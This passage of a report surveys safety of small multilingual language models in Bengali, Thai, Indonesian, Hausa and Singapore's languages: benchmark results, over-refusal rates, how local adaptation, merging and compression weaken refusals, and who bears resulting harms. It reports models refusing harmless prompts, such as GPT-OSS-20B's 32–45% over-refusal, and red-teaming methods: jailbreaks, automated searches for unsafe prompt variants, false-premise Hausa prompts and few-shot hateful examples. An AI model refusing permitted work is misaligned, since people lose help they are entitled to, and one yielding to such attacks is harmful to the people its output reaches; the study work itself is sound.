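SeaLLMs almost never helped with crimes or other malicious uses, but it gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the prompts about misinformation. Such answers could include false claims that damage someone's health, so the misinformation rate is more useful to the clinics in Jakarta than the overall rate of 7.2%.

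The results on Indonesian sensitivities need more cautious interpretation because this area includes answers that treat the supernatural as scientific fact or take one side in an unresolved historical dispute. These answers may be bad, but a deployer might reasonably consider them less serious than instructions for a crime.

### Newer models in all three languages

MSafeTemp uses the same method in all three languages, so they can be compared more directly. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues reported results for eight open-weight models, with about 2,900 translated HarmBench prompts and an average of about 170 localised ones per language. Each cell below gives the percentages of unsafe answers to translated prompts, unsafe answers to localised prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts, in that order.

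| Model | Bengali | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 / 0.0 / 3.1 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.6 / 0.0 / 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 / 0.0 / 27.6 | 0.3 / 0.7 / 38.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 32.9 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 3.4 / 1.6 / 14.1 | 1.1 / 0.7 / 24.2 | 0.6 / 0.0 / 32.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.6 / 0.5 / 4.1 | 2.6 / 1.4 / 1.7 | 4.2 / 0.5 / 2.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 9.2 / 5.2 / 7.5 | 11.1 / 18.9 / 10.9 | 8.3 / 12.6 / 15.6 |
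| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.0 / 9.8 / 1.2 | 4.5 / 0.7 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 0.0 / 14.3 |
| Apertus-70B | 18.2 / 8.3 / 1.9 | 13.1 / 11.9 / 5.0 | 8.9 / 4.5 / 9.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 25.1 / 15.5 / 1.5 | 12.2 / 12.6 / 6.2 | 6.9 / 2.5 / 11.5 |

Only GPT-OSS-20B and the two 8-billion-parameter Apertus models are small by the definition used here. Qwen3.5-27B has the best results in the table, with almost no unsafe answers and few needless refusals. GPT-OSS-20B is about as safe but needlessly refuses far more often. Averaged over all languages, its over-refusal rate was 32% on the HarmBench prompts and 45% on the WildGuardMix prompts, compared with 3.5% and 17% for Qwen.

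These over-refusal rates probably overstate how often ordinary users would be refused, because the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones and human raters disputed many of their labels. The 45% figure also excludes about a quarter of the WildGuardMix prompts, which GPT-OSS-20B never answered because it reached its output limit while reasoning. The model also refused 36% of the harmless HarmBench prompts in English, so its refusals aren't specific to Bengali or Thai.

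Some models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts less often in Bengali than in English. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the harmful prompts in English and 25.1% of the Bengali translations, while its over-refusal rate fell from 11.7% to 1.5%. Apertus-v1.5-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 3.4%, and its over-refusal rate fell from 33.0% to 14.1%. A tester who measured only over-refusal would conclude that both models work better in Bengali than in English.

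The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that Neuwinger and colleagues tested show the same trade-off. The table gives averages over all languages on the HarmBench prompts.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2% | 23% |
| Apertus-8B | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 22% | 3% |

Among these four models, the safer a model was on harmful prompts, the more harmless prompts it refused. Qwen3.5-27B's results show that this trade-off can be avoided.

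A model that rarely gives unsafe responses to direct requests may give them more often when someone tries to get round its refusals. Adding jailbreaks to the localised prompts raised Apertus-v1.5-8B's average unsafe-response rate from 1.8% to 24.6%. The rates for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.2%.

Even these two models sometimes give unsafe answers. MSafeTemp has about 870 translated variants of each harmful request. GPT-OSS-20B answered at least one variant unsafely for 74% of the requests, and Qwen3.5-27B did so for 42%. An ordinary user would rarely see such a failure, but an attacker could automate the search for a variant that works.

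MSafeTemp and BanglaSafe produced very different results for the Gemma 4 family. Gemma-4-31B answered 3.6% of MSafeTemp's translated Bengali prompts unsafely, while Gemma-4-26B gave partly or fully harmful answers to 90.8% of BanglaSafe's newspaper prompts. The models aren't identical, but the difference is probably mostly due to the tests. Across all of BanglaSafe, only 6.6% of Gemma-4-26B's answers were fully harmful, which is much closer to the MSafeTemp result.

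MSafeTemp mostly tests whether a model will carry out a plainly harmful request, while BanglaSafe also tests how much a model reveals when a request looks like journalism. BanglaSafe didn't include Qwen3.5-27B or GPT-OSS-20B, so their near-zero rates are weak evidence of how they would handle its newspaper prompts.

### Whether larger models are safer

In *ThaiSafetyBench*, larger models were consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family. But in Bengali, Islam and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a model's size and its unsafe-response rate. The rank correlation was 0.093, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

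That correlation seems to leave out the three small models that rarely gave unsafe answers. The paper reports it for "engaged" models, whose unsafe-answer rates start at 17.1%. Ranking all 12 open-weight models by the published rates gives a correlation of about 0.6, so the larger models in BanglaSafe were, if anything, less safe. With only 12 models, a few model families can produce such a result, and the two small Llama models strongly influence this one.

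Comparisons within families remove some of that influence, but they don't agree either. The table gives unsafe-response rates.

| Family and sizes | Test | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B and 70B | BanglaSafe, all versions | 8.4% | 41.9% |
| Llama, 8B and 70B | MSafeTemp, average of all languages | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 30B | BanglaSafe, all versions | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | BanglaSafe, all versions | 68.6% | 74.2% |
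| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | IndoSafety, formal Indonesian | 15.0% | 11.4% |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | MSafeTemp, translated Bengali | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | MSafeTemp, localised Thai | 18.9% | 11.9% |

The two Llama models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3), so they differ in more than size. But the tests ranked the same two models in opposite orders.

One possible reason is that extra knowledge makes answers safer on some prompts and less safe on others. In BanglaSafe, almost all of the larger Llama's unsafe answers were only partly harmful, and 3.9% of all its answers were fully harmful. A larger model may have enough information about crime in Bangladesh to write a detailed article where a smaller one refuses. The same kind of knowledge could help a model identify a Thai rumour as false. None of the studies tested this explanation.

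## What adapting a model to a local market does to its safety

Sahabat-AI is a family of models that two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, launched for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. In IndoSafety, its 9-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers almost four times as often as Gemma-2-9B, although both come from the same Google base model. The published history of Sahabat-AI suggests that it never learned Google's refusals, so training on local text probably didn't remove them. Developers who adapt a model that never learned refusals need to add safety training. If training on local text did remove the refusals, they need to change how they do that training.

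### The starting model and the local text

Developers often release a small model in two versions. The base version has only been pretrained, so it can continue a text but has not been trained to refuse requests. The instruct version has been trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Someone adapting the model to a local market can start from either version.

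The next step is usually continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of local text. This can be cheap. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) adapted an English model with 7 billion parameters to ten Asian languages for under $12,000 in computing costs. The paper tested the model's translation and commonsense reasoning, but did not cover instruction tuning.

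The training data in *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) consisted of 200 billion tokens, with 55% in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. The English text helps to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as training changes its weights. But ordinary English text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so it may preserve a model's English better than its refusals.

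One version of SEA-LION started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and continued pretraining weakened its ability to follow instructions. Ng and colleagues' figures imply that its score on IFEval, an English test of instruction following, fell from 77 to about 59 out of 100. Later training and merging raised it to 80. Models learn to refuse requests at the same late stage as they learn to follow instructions, so refusals may have weakened too, but Ng and colleagues did not measure them. There is less reason to expect refusals to have recovered, because the later training aimed to make the model more helpful.

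*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes more direct evidence. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) taught a model a low-resource language using LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The model's refusals got worse even though the training data contained nothing harmful. This shows that learning a language can weaken refusals, but not how often it does.

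Adapting a model in one language may also make it less safe in others. In another experiment that Dan and colleagues describe, Poppi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a small toxic dataset in one language and found that safety collapsed in other languages. Their analysis suggests that languages partly share the parameters that support safe behaviour. Because the experiment used harmful data, it is weaker evidence about ordinary adaptation, but it is a good reason to retest a model in English after training it on Indonesian.

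### Instruction tuning without refusals

After a base model has learned good Indonesian, developers train it on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning) to make it a useful assistant. They often then train it on preference data (preference tuning). Developers may call this second step "alignment", but it doesn't teach the model to refuse requests unless the preferred answers include refusals.

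Ng and colleagues first trained their model on about 9.5 million instruction pairs, mostly in English and focused on reasoning, mathematics and code. They then used 7.3 million more, including 5 million that larger Gemma and Qwen models had generated in Southeast Asian languages. In preference tuning, they prioritised scores on a test of conversation. A model can learn from such data to answer Indonesian questions well even if the data contains none that it should refuse. The larger models may have refused some requests while generating the data, in which case the new model could learn some caution by accident.

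### Tracing Sahabat-AI's ancestry

The comparison between Sahabat-AI and Gemma uses 2,014 formal Indonesian prompts from IndoSafety, separate from the 500 that Azmi and colleagues also produced in regional languages. The percentages correspond to these counts:

Gemma-2-9B: 5.2% × 2,014 ≈ 105 unsafe answers

Sahabat-AI: 19.3% × 2,014 ≈ 389 unsafe answers

The difference is 14.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The Gemma model here is Google's instruct version. Three model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, show whether Sahabat-AI came from it. They are AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3*, GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1* and a copy of the card for the finished assistant, NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*. The steps were:

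1. Google released the Gemma-2-9B base model.
2. AI Singapore, a national research programme, continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens to make the SEA-LION v3 base model.
3. GoTo and AI Singapore continued the pretraining on another 50 billion tokens, about 55% of them Indonesian, to make the Sahabat-AI base model.
4. They fine-tuned that model on about 771,000 instruction pairs, put it through a step that the card calls "on-policy alignment", and merged the best versions.

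Sahabat-AI and Google's instruct model share an ancestor, but Google added its safety training after the two lines had split, and no model in this sequence was built from the instruct model. All three model cards also include a warning that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that developers and users should do their own safety fine-tuning. The finished assistant's card includes both this warning and the "alignment" step.

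Sources differ on the second step. Nguyen and colleagues write that both versions of SEA-LION v3 started from instruct models, and one passage in Ng and colleagues' paper suggests the same. However, two more direct sources name the Gemma base model: AI Singapore's model card and the part of Ng and colleagues' paper that explains the choice of models.

If the model cards are right, the counts of 105 and 389 unsafe answers come from a model that had Google's safety training and a related model that did not. The difference therefore doesn't show how much training on Indonesian text reduced safety, if at all. A tester could measure that by giving the original Gemma base model the same instruction tuning as Sahabat-AI, without the continued pretraining, and comparing the two.

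About three quarters of the prompts are questions, and an accurate answer to a misleading question can be safe without being a refusal. This may be one reason Sahabat-AI did no worse than 19.3% without safety training. Its developers also used many machine-generated instructions, which may have included some refusals.

Sahabat-AI scored higher than Gemma's instruct version on the ability tests that Sahabat-AI's developers published, averaging 61.2 against 56.4 across Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. A company that looked only at those scores would have chosen the less safe model. The scores come from SEA-HELM, a test suite that has a safety section, but Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEA-HELM* that this section tests whether a model can detect toxic text. A model that does this well could still write toxic text on request.

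Local knowledge did not bring caution about local subjects either. On IndoSafety's prompts about Indonesian sensitivities, Sahabat-AI's unsafe-response rate was between 25% and 45%.

### Other regional models

The same 2,014 prompts give mixed results for other regional models:

| Regional model | Unsafe answers | Original model for comparison | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahabat-AI-9B | 19.3% | Gemma-2-9B instruct | 5.2% |
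| Sailor2-8B | 36.7% | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 21.1% |
| SEA-LION v3, if Llama-based | 13.3% | Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 24.4% |
| SEA-LION v3, if Gemma-based | 13.3% | Gemma-2-9B instruct | 5.2% |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 8.5% | Its Qwen2 original was not in the test | – |

Sailor2 gave about 739 unsafe answers and Qwen about 425. As with Sahabat-AI, the two models are related, but neither was built directly from the other. Sea AI Lab's *Sailor2* describes how the developers expanded the Qwen2.5-7B base model to 8 billion parameters, to reduce the risk that it would forget English and Chinese, and then continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens.

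The Sahabat-AI cards include a warning that the models lack safety training, but the available history of Sailor2 has no such warning. Sailor2 went through two rounds of instruction tuning and two of preference tuning, yet it was still less safe in Indonesian than Qwen was after its own post-training. Azmi and colleagues later cut Sailor2's unsafe-response rate sharply with a short round of safety training, so the problem was probably a lack of suitable examples, not an inability to learn from them.

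SEA-LION appears twice in the table because Azmi and colleagues identify it inconsistently. They name the 9-billion-parameter version, which is based on Gemma, in their results, but the 8-billion-parameter version, which is based on Llama, in a footnote. The 13.3% result could therefore support opposite conclusions about adaptation. The adapted model was much safer than the instruct model it started from if they tested the Llama version, but less safe than Google's instruct model if they tested the Gemma version.

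SeaLLMs-v3 did well in both Indonesian and Thai. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its developers updated only a small subset of parameters linked to each language, trained one language at a time and merged the results. Changing so few parameters might preserve more of a model's existing behaviour, but without a result for Qwen2, we cannot tell whether SeaLLMs-v3 kept its refusals or learned them later. Its developers had also considered local safety in earlier versions, and *SeaLLMs* (2023) describes a test set for those versions with safety questions that linguists wrote for individual countries.

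These models date from 2024. AI Singapore has since built SEA-LION v4 on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 using different training data, so the results for v3 may not apply to v4.

Half of the 24 models in *ThaiSafetyBench* are adapted for Thai or for Southeast Asia. Some adapted models were safer than their originals and others less safe, with no consistent trend. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on the quality of the training data, including whether developers add safety examples or filter out malicious text. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training otherwise identical models on different data.

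The comparison may also favour one Thai model family, Typhoon2. About a fifth of the benchmark's prompts come from a dataset that Typhoon2's developers had used for safety training, so the four Typhoon2 models tested may have already learned how to answer some of them.

### Merging the original model back in

An adapter can restore some lost or missing behaviour by merging models, which means combining their weights without further training. This works when the models share an ancestor, because their weights then still correspond to one another. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, used it to adapt Gemma 3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. They trained the Gemma base model on local text and instructions, then calculated each weight of the merged model like this:

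merged = base + α × (instruct − base) + β × (local − base)

The first bracket is how much Google's instruction and safety training changed the weight, and the second is how much the local training changed it. For Chichewa, the researchers set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6. If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.5 in the instruct model and 0.8 in the local model, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2), or 1.08.

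Zamir and colleagues checked the models with three English tests of bias and toxicity. These are the results for the Chichewa model with 4 billion parameters:

| Test | Gemma 3 instruct | Chichewa model before merging | Chichewa model after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, social bias (higher is better) | 59.34 | 48.66 | 54.25 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity (higher is better) | 81.49 | 42.45 | 77.55 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |

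Merging closed about 90% of the gap on ToxiGen, 75% on RealToxicityPrompts and 52% on BBQ. The merged 12-billion-parameter model did slightly better than Gemma on the first two tests in the table but remained worse on the third.

The results before merging are also relevant to *ThaiSafetyBench*'s explanation. Zamir and colleagues had removed toxic and harmful material from their pretraining text, but the unmerged model still scored far worse than Gemma's instruct version. Filtering the text evidently did not replace the training Google had added.

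None of these tests measures refusals, and none is in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues think that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. Choosing α and β by Chichewa scores alone is also risky. Those scores kept rising until the local share reached 0.7, so a team that cared only about Chichewa would give Google's training less weight, and it wouldn't notice any loss of refusals unless it tested for that too.

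Ng and colleagues also merged Google's instruct model into the Gemma version of SEA-LION, mainly to recover helpfulness and other abilities. The merge could also have restored some refusals. The Sahabat-AI card mentions merging only the best-performing checkpoints and doesn't identify Google's instruct model as one of them.

### Compression for cheap hardware

AI Singapore chose the 9-billion-parameter Gemma partly because many places in Southeast Asia have limited resources for running larger models, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. That model takes up 18 gigabytes uncompressed. A compressed copy of Sahabat-AI on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, takes up about 5 gigabytes because it stores most weights in roughly 4 bits instead of 16.

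Compressing a model to four bits per weight leaves only 16 possible values, so the weights have to be rounded. If the available values were 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 would become 0.2. Each error is small, but together they can change an answer when a model is close to undecided. Aziz and colleagues found that the signal behind refusals is weaker in low-resource languages, so those refusals may be especially fragile. For example, a model that only just refuses a request in Sundanese could comply after compression.

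Compression could also have the opposite effect, lowering a model's unsafe-response rate simply because its Sundanese is worse and its answers are less usable. Pruning, which removes parameters instead of rounding them, raises the same problem. A tester can check for both effects by giving the full and compressed models the same harmful and harmless prompts and recording whether each answer makes sense.

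### Testing the finished model

Google, AI Singapore, GoTo and the person who compressed the model each changed or repackaged it before the compressed Sahabat-AI was available to download. Google's safety results apply to a different branch of the family, and IndoSafety's 19.3% applies to the uncompressed release. A deployer needs results for the exact file it will deploy.

A random sample of 100 prompts can be enough for a first check. At the rates in IndoSafety, Gemma would give about 5 unsafe answers and Sahabat-AI about 19, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Detecting smaller changes takes more prompts.

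The firm in Jakarta can learn more than the clinics that use its model, because it has the versions from before and after each stage. If it starts from an instruct model, it can run the same prompts on the original and again after each step of continued pretraining, instruction tuning, merging and compression. A jump in unsafe answers after one step would show the firm where to look for the cause. If it starts from a base model, it has no trained refusals to preserve and has to plan its own safety training.

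## How an unsafe answer becomes a harm, and who bears it

A dangerous or mistaken answer causes injury only if the person who asked acts on it without first getting a correction from a nurse, a relative or a web search. Safety tests measure only whether answers are unsafe, so a model that gives unsafe answers to 10% of test questions could cause many injuries or none.

The person harmed by an unsafe answer may not be the one who asked for it. Someone who follows bad advice about a medicine risks their own health, but a fraudster who gets a model to write scam messages harms whoever believes them. Refusals can also do harm. If a model refuses to answer an ordinary question about contraception, the person who asked may go without help.

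### Poisons mistaken for food

The clearest example of a dangerous answer to a user is in Hausa, which more than 100 million people speak. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) questioned GPT-OSS-20B through its public website, under the rules of a contest to find flaws in the model. A typical series of prompts began with a neutral request to reason step by step, then introduced a false or slanted assumption.

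Two of the prompts asked how *fiya-fiya* and *shinkafar bera* benefit human health. *Fiya-fiya* is a poisonous insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, literally "rat's rice", is a rat poison that contains aluminium phosphide. The model described *fiya-fiya* as moringa leaf and praised its health benefits. It described *shinkafar bera* as a locust and began to list what 100 grams of it contain.

Inuwa-Dutse then asked 61 people about the two products. Sixty knew the products were toxic, and the other person had never heard of them. The survey shows how basic the model's mistake was, but also suggests that most Hausa speakers would notice it. The answer is most dangerous to someone who finds a packet at home and doesn't recognise the name.

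Inuwa-Dutse blames "linguistic reward hacking", in which the model favours fluent Hausa over safety, and reports that polite phrases such as *mun gode* (thank you) made its answers less careful. The paper doesn't compare the same prompts with and without these phrases. A simpler explanation is that the model hadn't learned the words and gave them made-up meanings. It did the same with harmless words, giving planting dates for *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a cake).

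The study has other limits. Its questions about the poisons assumed that they had benefits, which makes a bad answer more likely. Inuwa-Dutse reports that the failures recurred in every run but doesn't say how many runs there were. He also didn't ask the model the same questions in English. The study therefore shows that such answers occur in Hausa, but not how often, or whether English speakers would get better ones.

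GPT-OSS-20B refuses almost every harmful request in MSafeTemp, but that result is weak evidence about this kind of failure. Asking whether something is good to eat is not a harmful request, and refusing to answer would only partly solve the problem. The answer needs to identify the product correctly or state that the model cannot identify it.

Mistakes can also cost people money. If an Indonesian asks whether it is safe to send an online lender a photo of their identity card and the model's answer is a mistaken yes, someone could take out a loan in their name. Self-harm is different because the person may be alone and in no state to look for a second opinion. In BanglaSafe, about a quarter of the answers to self-harm prompts were fully harmful.

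### Services already in use

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit organisation in Kenya, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. PROMPTS is an example of both why a health service might want an open-weight model and what could go wrong. Jacaranda adapted Meta's Llama 3 to Swahili, then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers. According to AWS's *Jacaranda Health case study*, PROMPTS receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and the model can respond to 70% of them, which frees staff for urgent clinical questions. AWS sells cloud computing to Jacaranda, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the project favourably.

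Many of the women who use PROMPTS have few other places to check an answer. In its entry for MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, Jacaranda says its users include adolescents and women who are poor or live in rural areas, with few formal channels for asking questions or giving feedback. In Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide*, Jacaranda's technology director says many of them can't just search Google.

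The director also gave an initial accuracy target of about 85%. At that level, 1,050 of every 7,000 answers would be inaccurate. Most of these errors might be trivial, and staff might catch others, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many concern symptoms that need hospital care.

Jacaranda has since extended its model to Hausa and Yoruba. eHealth Africa, its partner in Nigeria, describes plans for a pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano State. The quality of that adaptation matters because an unadapted Llama-3.1-8B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts in Anyanwu and colleagues' test.

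Indonesia's best-known regional model, Sahabat-AI, now reaches the public mainly in larger versions. GoTo's *Sahabat-AI Gets Smarter* (2025) announced a chat service in the GoPay payment app, which has millions of users. The service runs on a 70-billion-parameter model, far larger than a small model. A separate phone app followed in February 2026. *Indonesia launches Sahabat-AI app to drive local AI* (Tarre, 2026) lists students, businesses and public institutions among the app's intended users, and healthcare and public services among its possible uses. In October, The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), a sponsored article, reported the release of a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian and four regional languages.

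IndoSafety's results for the 9-billion-parameter Sahabat-AI therefore don't show how safe these apps are. They are more relevant to the people who downloaded the 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions, which GoTo said had passed 35,000 downloads by June 2025. The download count doesn't show how many copies ended up in services, or what those services do.

The downloaded models may also lack protections that the apps have. Indosat and the Indonesian government say the phone app has layered guardrails suited to local norms. NVIDIA describes separate guardrail software around an early version that Indosat fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. Someone who downloads only the weights has to install such software themselves.

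People have built small models for Bengali and Thai, but that doesn't show that the public relies on them. *TituLLMs* (2025) describes small Bengali models adapted from Llama 3.2, and half the models in *ThaiSafetyBench* are adapted for Thai or Southeast Asia. Such models could be running in thousands of private services or in hardly any.

### An illustrative calculation

A deployer can use a test result to estimate roughly how many unsafe answers a model will give. The figures below are hypothetical.

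Suppose a health service in Bengali receives 300,000 messages a month, about as many as PROMPTS. Suppose also that 1% of them are risky, meaning that a bad answer could injure someone. For the unsafe-response rate, take Gaikwad's result for Llama-3.1-8B in Bengali, which was 8 unsafe answers to 75 prompts:

unsafe answers = messages × risky share × unsafe-response rate

unsafe answers = 300,000 × 1% × 10.7% ≈ 320 a month

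If staff correct half of these answers, and 5% of the people who receive the rest act on them, that makes 8 people a month (320 × 50% × 5%). Some of them would come to no harm.

The estimate of 320 unsafe answers a month is very uncertain. Gaikwad's test was so small that the true rate could be from 5.5% to 19.7%, or 165 to 591 unsafe answers a month. The test also used HarmBench's harmful requests, so Llama's rate on questions about pregnancy could be quite different. In English, Llama gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts, but that result is still consistent with up to about 147 unsafe answers a month.

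The risky share matters just as much. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the 320 would fall to 32. A deployer can estimate this share by reading a random sample of its own messages, with users' consent.

In the same example, the other 297,000 messages are harmless. If the model refuses 1% of them, 2,970 people a month don't get an answer, which is about nine needless refusals for every unsafe answer. Most would be a minor nuisance, but a few might lead women not to ask anyone else.

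### Hate speech in Singapore's languages

Some harms fall on people who never use the model. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) studied one such harm in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* using SGToxicGuard, a test of hate speech in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. In one task, they gave each model a hateful statement and asked it to write an engaging tweet that kept the meaning but would look acceptable to its audience.

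The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a hateful tweet. GPT-4o mini judged all the tweets, including its own.

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
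| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |

Every model wrote hateful tweets more often in the other four languages than in English. Qwen wrote them for about one request in 800 in English and more than one in three in Tamil. SeaLLMs, which had done well on safety tests in Indonesian and Thai, wrote them for 39% of requests in Malay, a close relative of Indonesian.

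Hu and colleagues conclude that toxicity is strongly linked to low-resource languages. Their results are better evidence of a gap between English and the other languages than of a steady decline as resources shrink, since Llama's worst language was Chinese. The comparison with English is also inexact, because there were 2,563 English statements but only 1,581 Malay ones, and some local statements contain slurs with no English counterpart.

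In a second task, models had to reply to a hateful remark in a conversation. Most rarely gave hateful replies until the researchers showed them two examples of such replies. With those examples, SEA-LION's rate of hateful replies in Tamil rose from 0.1% to 58.4%. A company that runs a chat service can watch for users who paste in such examples, but it can't monitor someone running a private copy of the model.

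The third task tested for prejudice by asking models to complete hateful statements with one of fifteen social groups or with "I am not sure". Mistral chose a racial group more than 90% of the time in all four local languages but 18% of the time in English. However, 82% of its English answers were invalid and the researchers counted these as neutral, so the English figure doesn't show that Mistral is fair in English. Its choices in the local languages were so uniform that it may have been following the layout of the list.

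These tests don't show how much harm the tweets would cause, because Hu and colleagues didn't test whether readers would believe or share them. People write hateful posts without help, and a model adds most when it lets someone write convincingly in a language they barely speak, or produce hundreds of variations. The harm from fraud and disinformation likewise depends on how many people a message reaches and how many of them it deceives.

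### People refused legitimate help

*IndicSafe* includes 125 harmless prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, such as a question about the capital of the Indian state of Kerala. Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 77 of the 125 (61.6%) in Punjabi. It refused 30.4% in Bengali, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 21.6%. These rates are the extremes, and *IndicSafe* gives an overall range of 4% to 9% for harmless prompts. Both models are several generations old.

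The same Mistral model gave answers labelled unsafe to 45.5% of all prompts, so a Punjabi speaker might get a refusal to a harmless question and help with a harmful one. But the instructions for GPT-4o, the judge, also defined factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so some of Mistral's "unsafe" answers may have been mistakes about harmless subjects.

*IndicSafe* found that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across all twelve can be this low even when most of the answers get the same label. If the answer in each language independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would get it only about 14% of the time. Even so, people who ask the same question in different languages can be treated quite differently.

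In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that speakers of low-resource languages suffer a "dual curse" in which models give them more harmful content and less useful help. They trace part of the second problem to refusals, which they say exclude people from legitimate assistance, push them towards English or less regulated services, and can act as a soft form of censorship. For example, if a model refuses to discuss a massacre in the language of the people it happened to, it keeps them from learning about part of their own history.

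Lucas and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than their argument. They open by claiming that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese but refuses to discuss Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66. They cite the January 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which predates GPT-5, and later in the paper they attribute much the same behaviour to GPT-4. They also acknowledge that their central figures come mainly from that one study and need replication.

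Shen and colleagues found that models followed instructions about 20 percentage points less often in low-resource languages. That measure includes off-topic and nonsensical answers, so it can't show how often models refused legitimate questions. Results for newer models don't always fit the idea of a dual curse either. In MSafeTemp, Olmo-3.1-32B was much less safe in Bengali than in English, but it refused fewer harmless prompts there.

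Lucas and colleagues also write that safety training "creates the gap" between languages, and Shen and colleagues did find no such gap in base models. Lucas and colleagues report that safety training lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 77.4% to 35.6% in high-resource languages and from 80.4% to 57.0% in low-resource ones. Speakers of low-resource languages were therefore better protected than before, but the rate fell by only 23 points in their languages, compared with 42 points in high-resource ones.

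### Who pays and who could prevent it

A small model's mistakes often harm people other than those who save money by using it. A clinic that automates most of its replies needs fewer staff on the phones. If a dangerous reply injures a patient, the clinic may never learn of it. Legal liability could make the clinic pay for some of the harm, but only if the patient can show what happened.

Who could have prevented the harm depends on where the model was running:

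| Harm | Who bears it | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad health or money advice from an online service | The user | The deployer, by testing the model and sending risky questions to staff |
| Bad advice from a model running offline on a phone | The user | The app's maker, mostly before release |
| Hateful posts or scams from a private copy | People who never used the model | The developer before release, and later the platforms that carry the messages |
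| Refusal of a legitimate question | The user | The developer or adapter in training, and the deployer in testing |

For an online service, the deployer is in the best position to act because it knows who its users are, can read a sample of conversations, and can decide that the model should never answer certain questions alone. But the Sahabat-AI model cards also include an instruction for developers and users to do their own safety training, which a small clinic that chose the model because it was cheap probably can't afford. It would usually be cheaper for the organization that adapted the model to do that training once for everyone who downloads it.

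An offline farming assistant is a harder case. A farmer in rural Bangladesh can use it without a connection, but that also means nobody else sees its answer about how much pesticide to mix. The maker can limit the subjects it covers and test those carefully, but after that the farmer has little protection against a wrong answer.

Targets of hate speech and fraud are in the weakest position. They didn't choose the model, can't switch to a safer one, and may not know that a model was involved. If the person responsible ran a private copy, they have no deployer to complain to.

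Some users also pay more before anything goes wrong. Services often charge by the token, and text in some non-Latin scripts uses more tokens. Lucas and colleagues cite research in which an equivalent exchange costs up to 5.6 times as much.

### Whether reports reach developers

Developers can correct a model after release if they hear about its failures. Gaikwad argues that this works less well outside English. Incident databases, which collect cases of AI causing harm, rely mostly on English-language news, according to a 2025 study by Allaham and colleagues that Gaikwad cites. A failure that appears only in a Hausa conversation or a Bengali newspaper may never enter these databases. Faster updates wouldn't solve this, because they would only speed up fixes for failures developers already know about.

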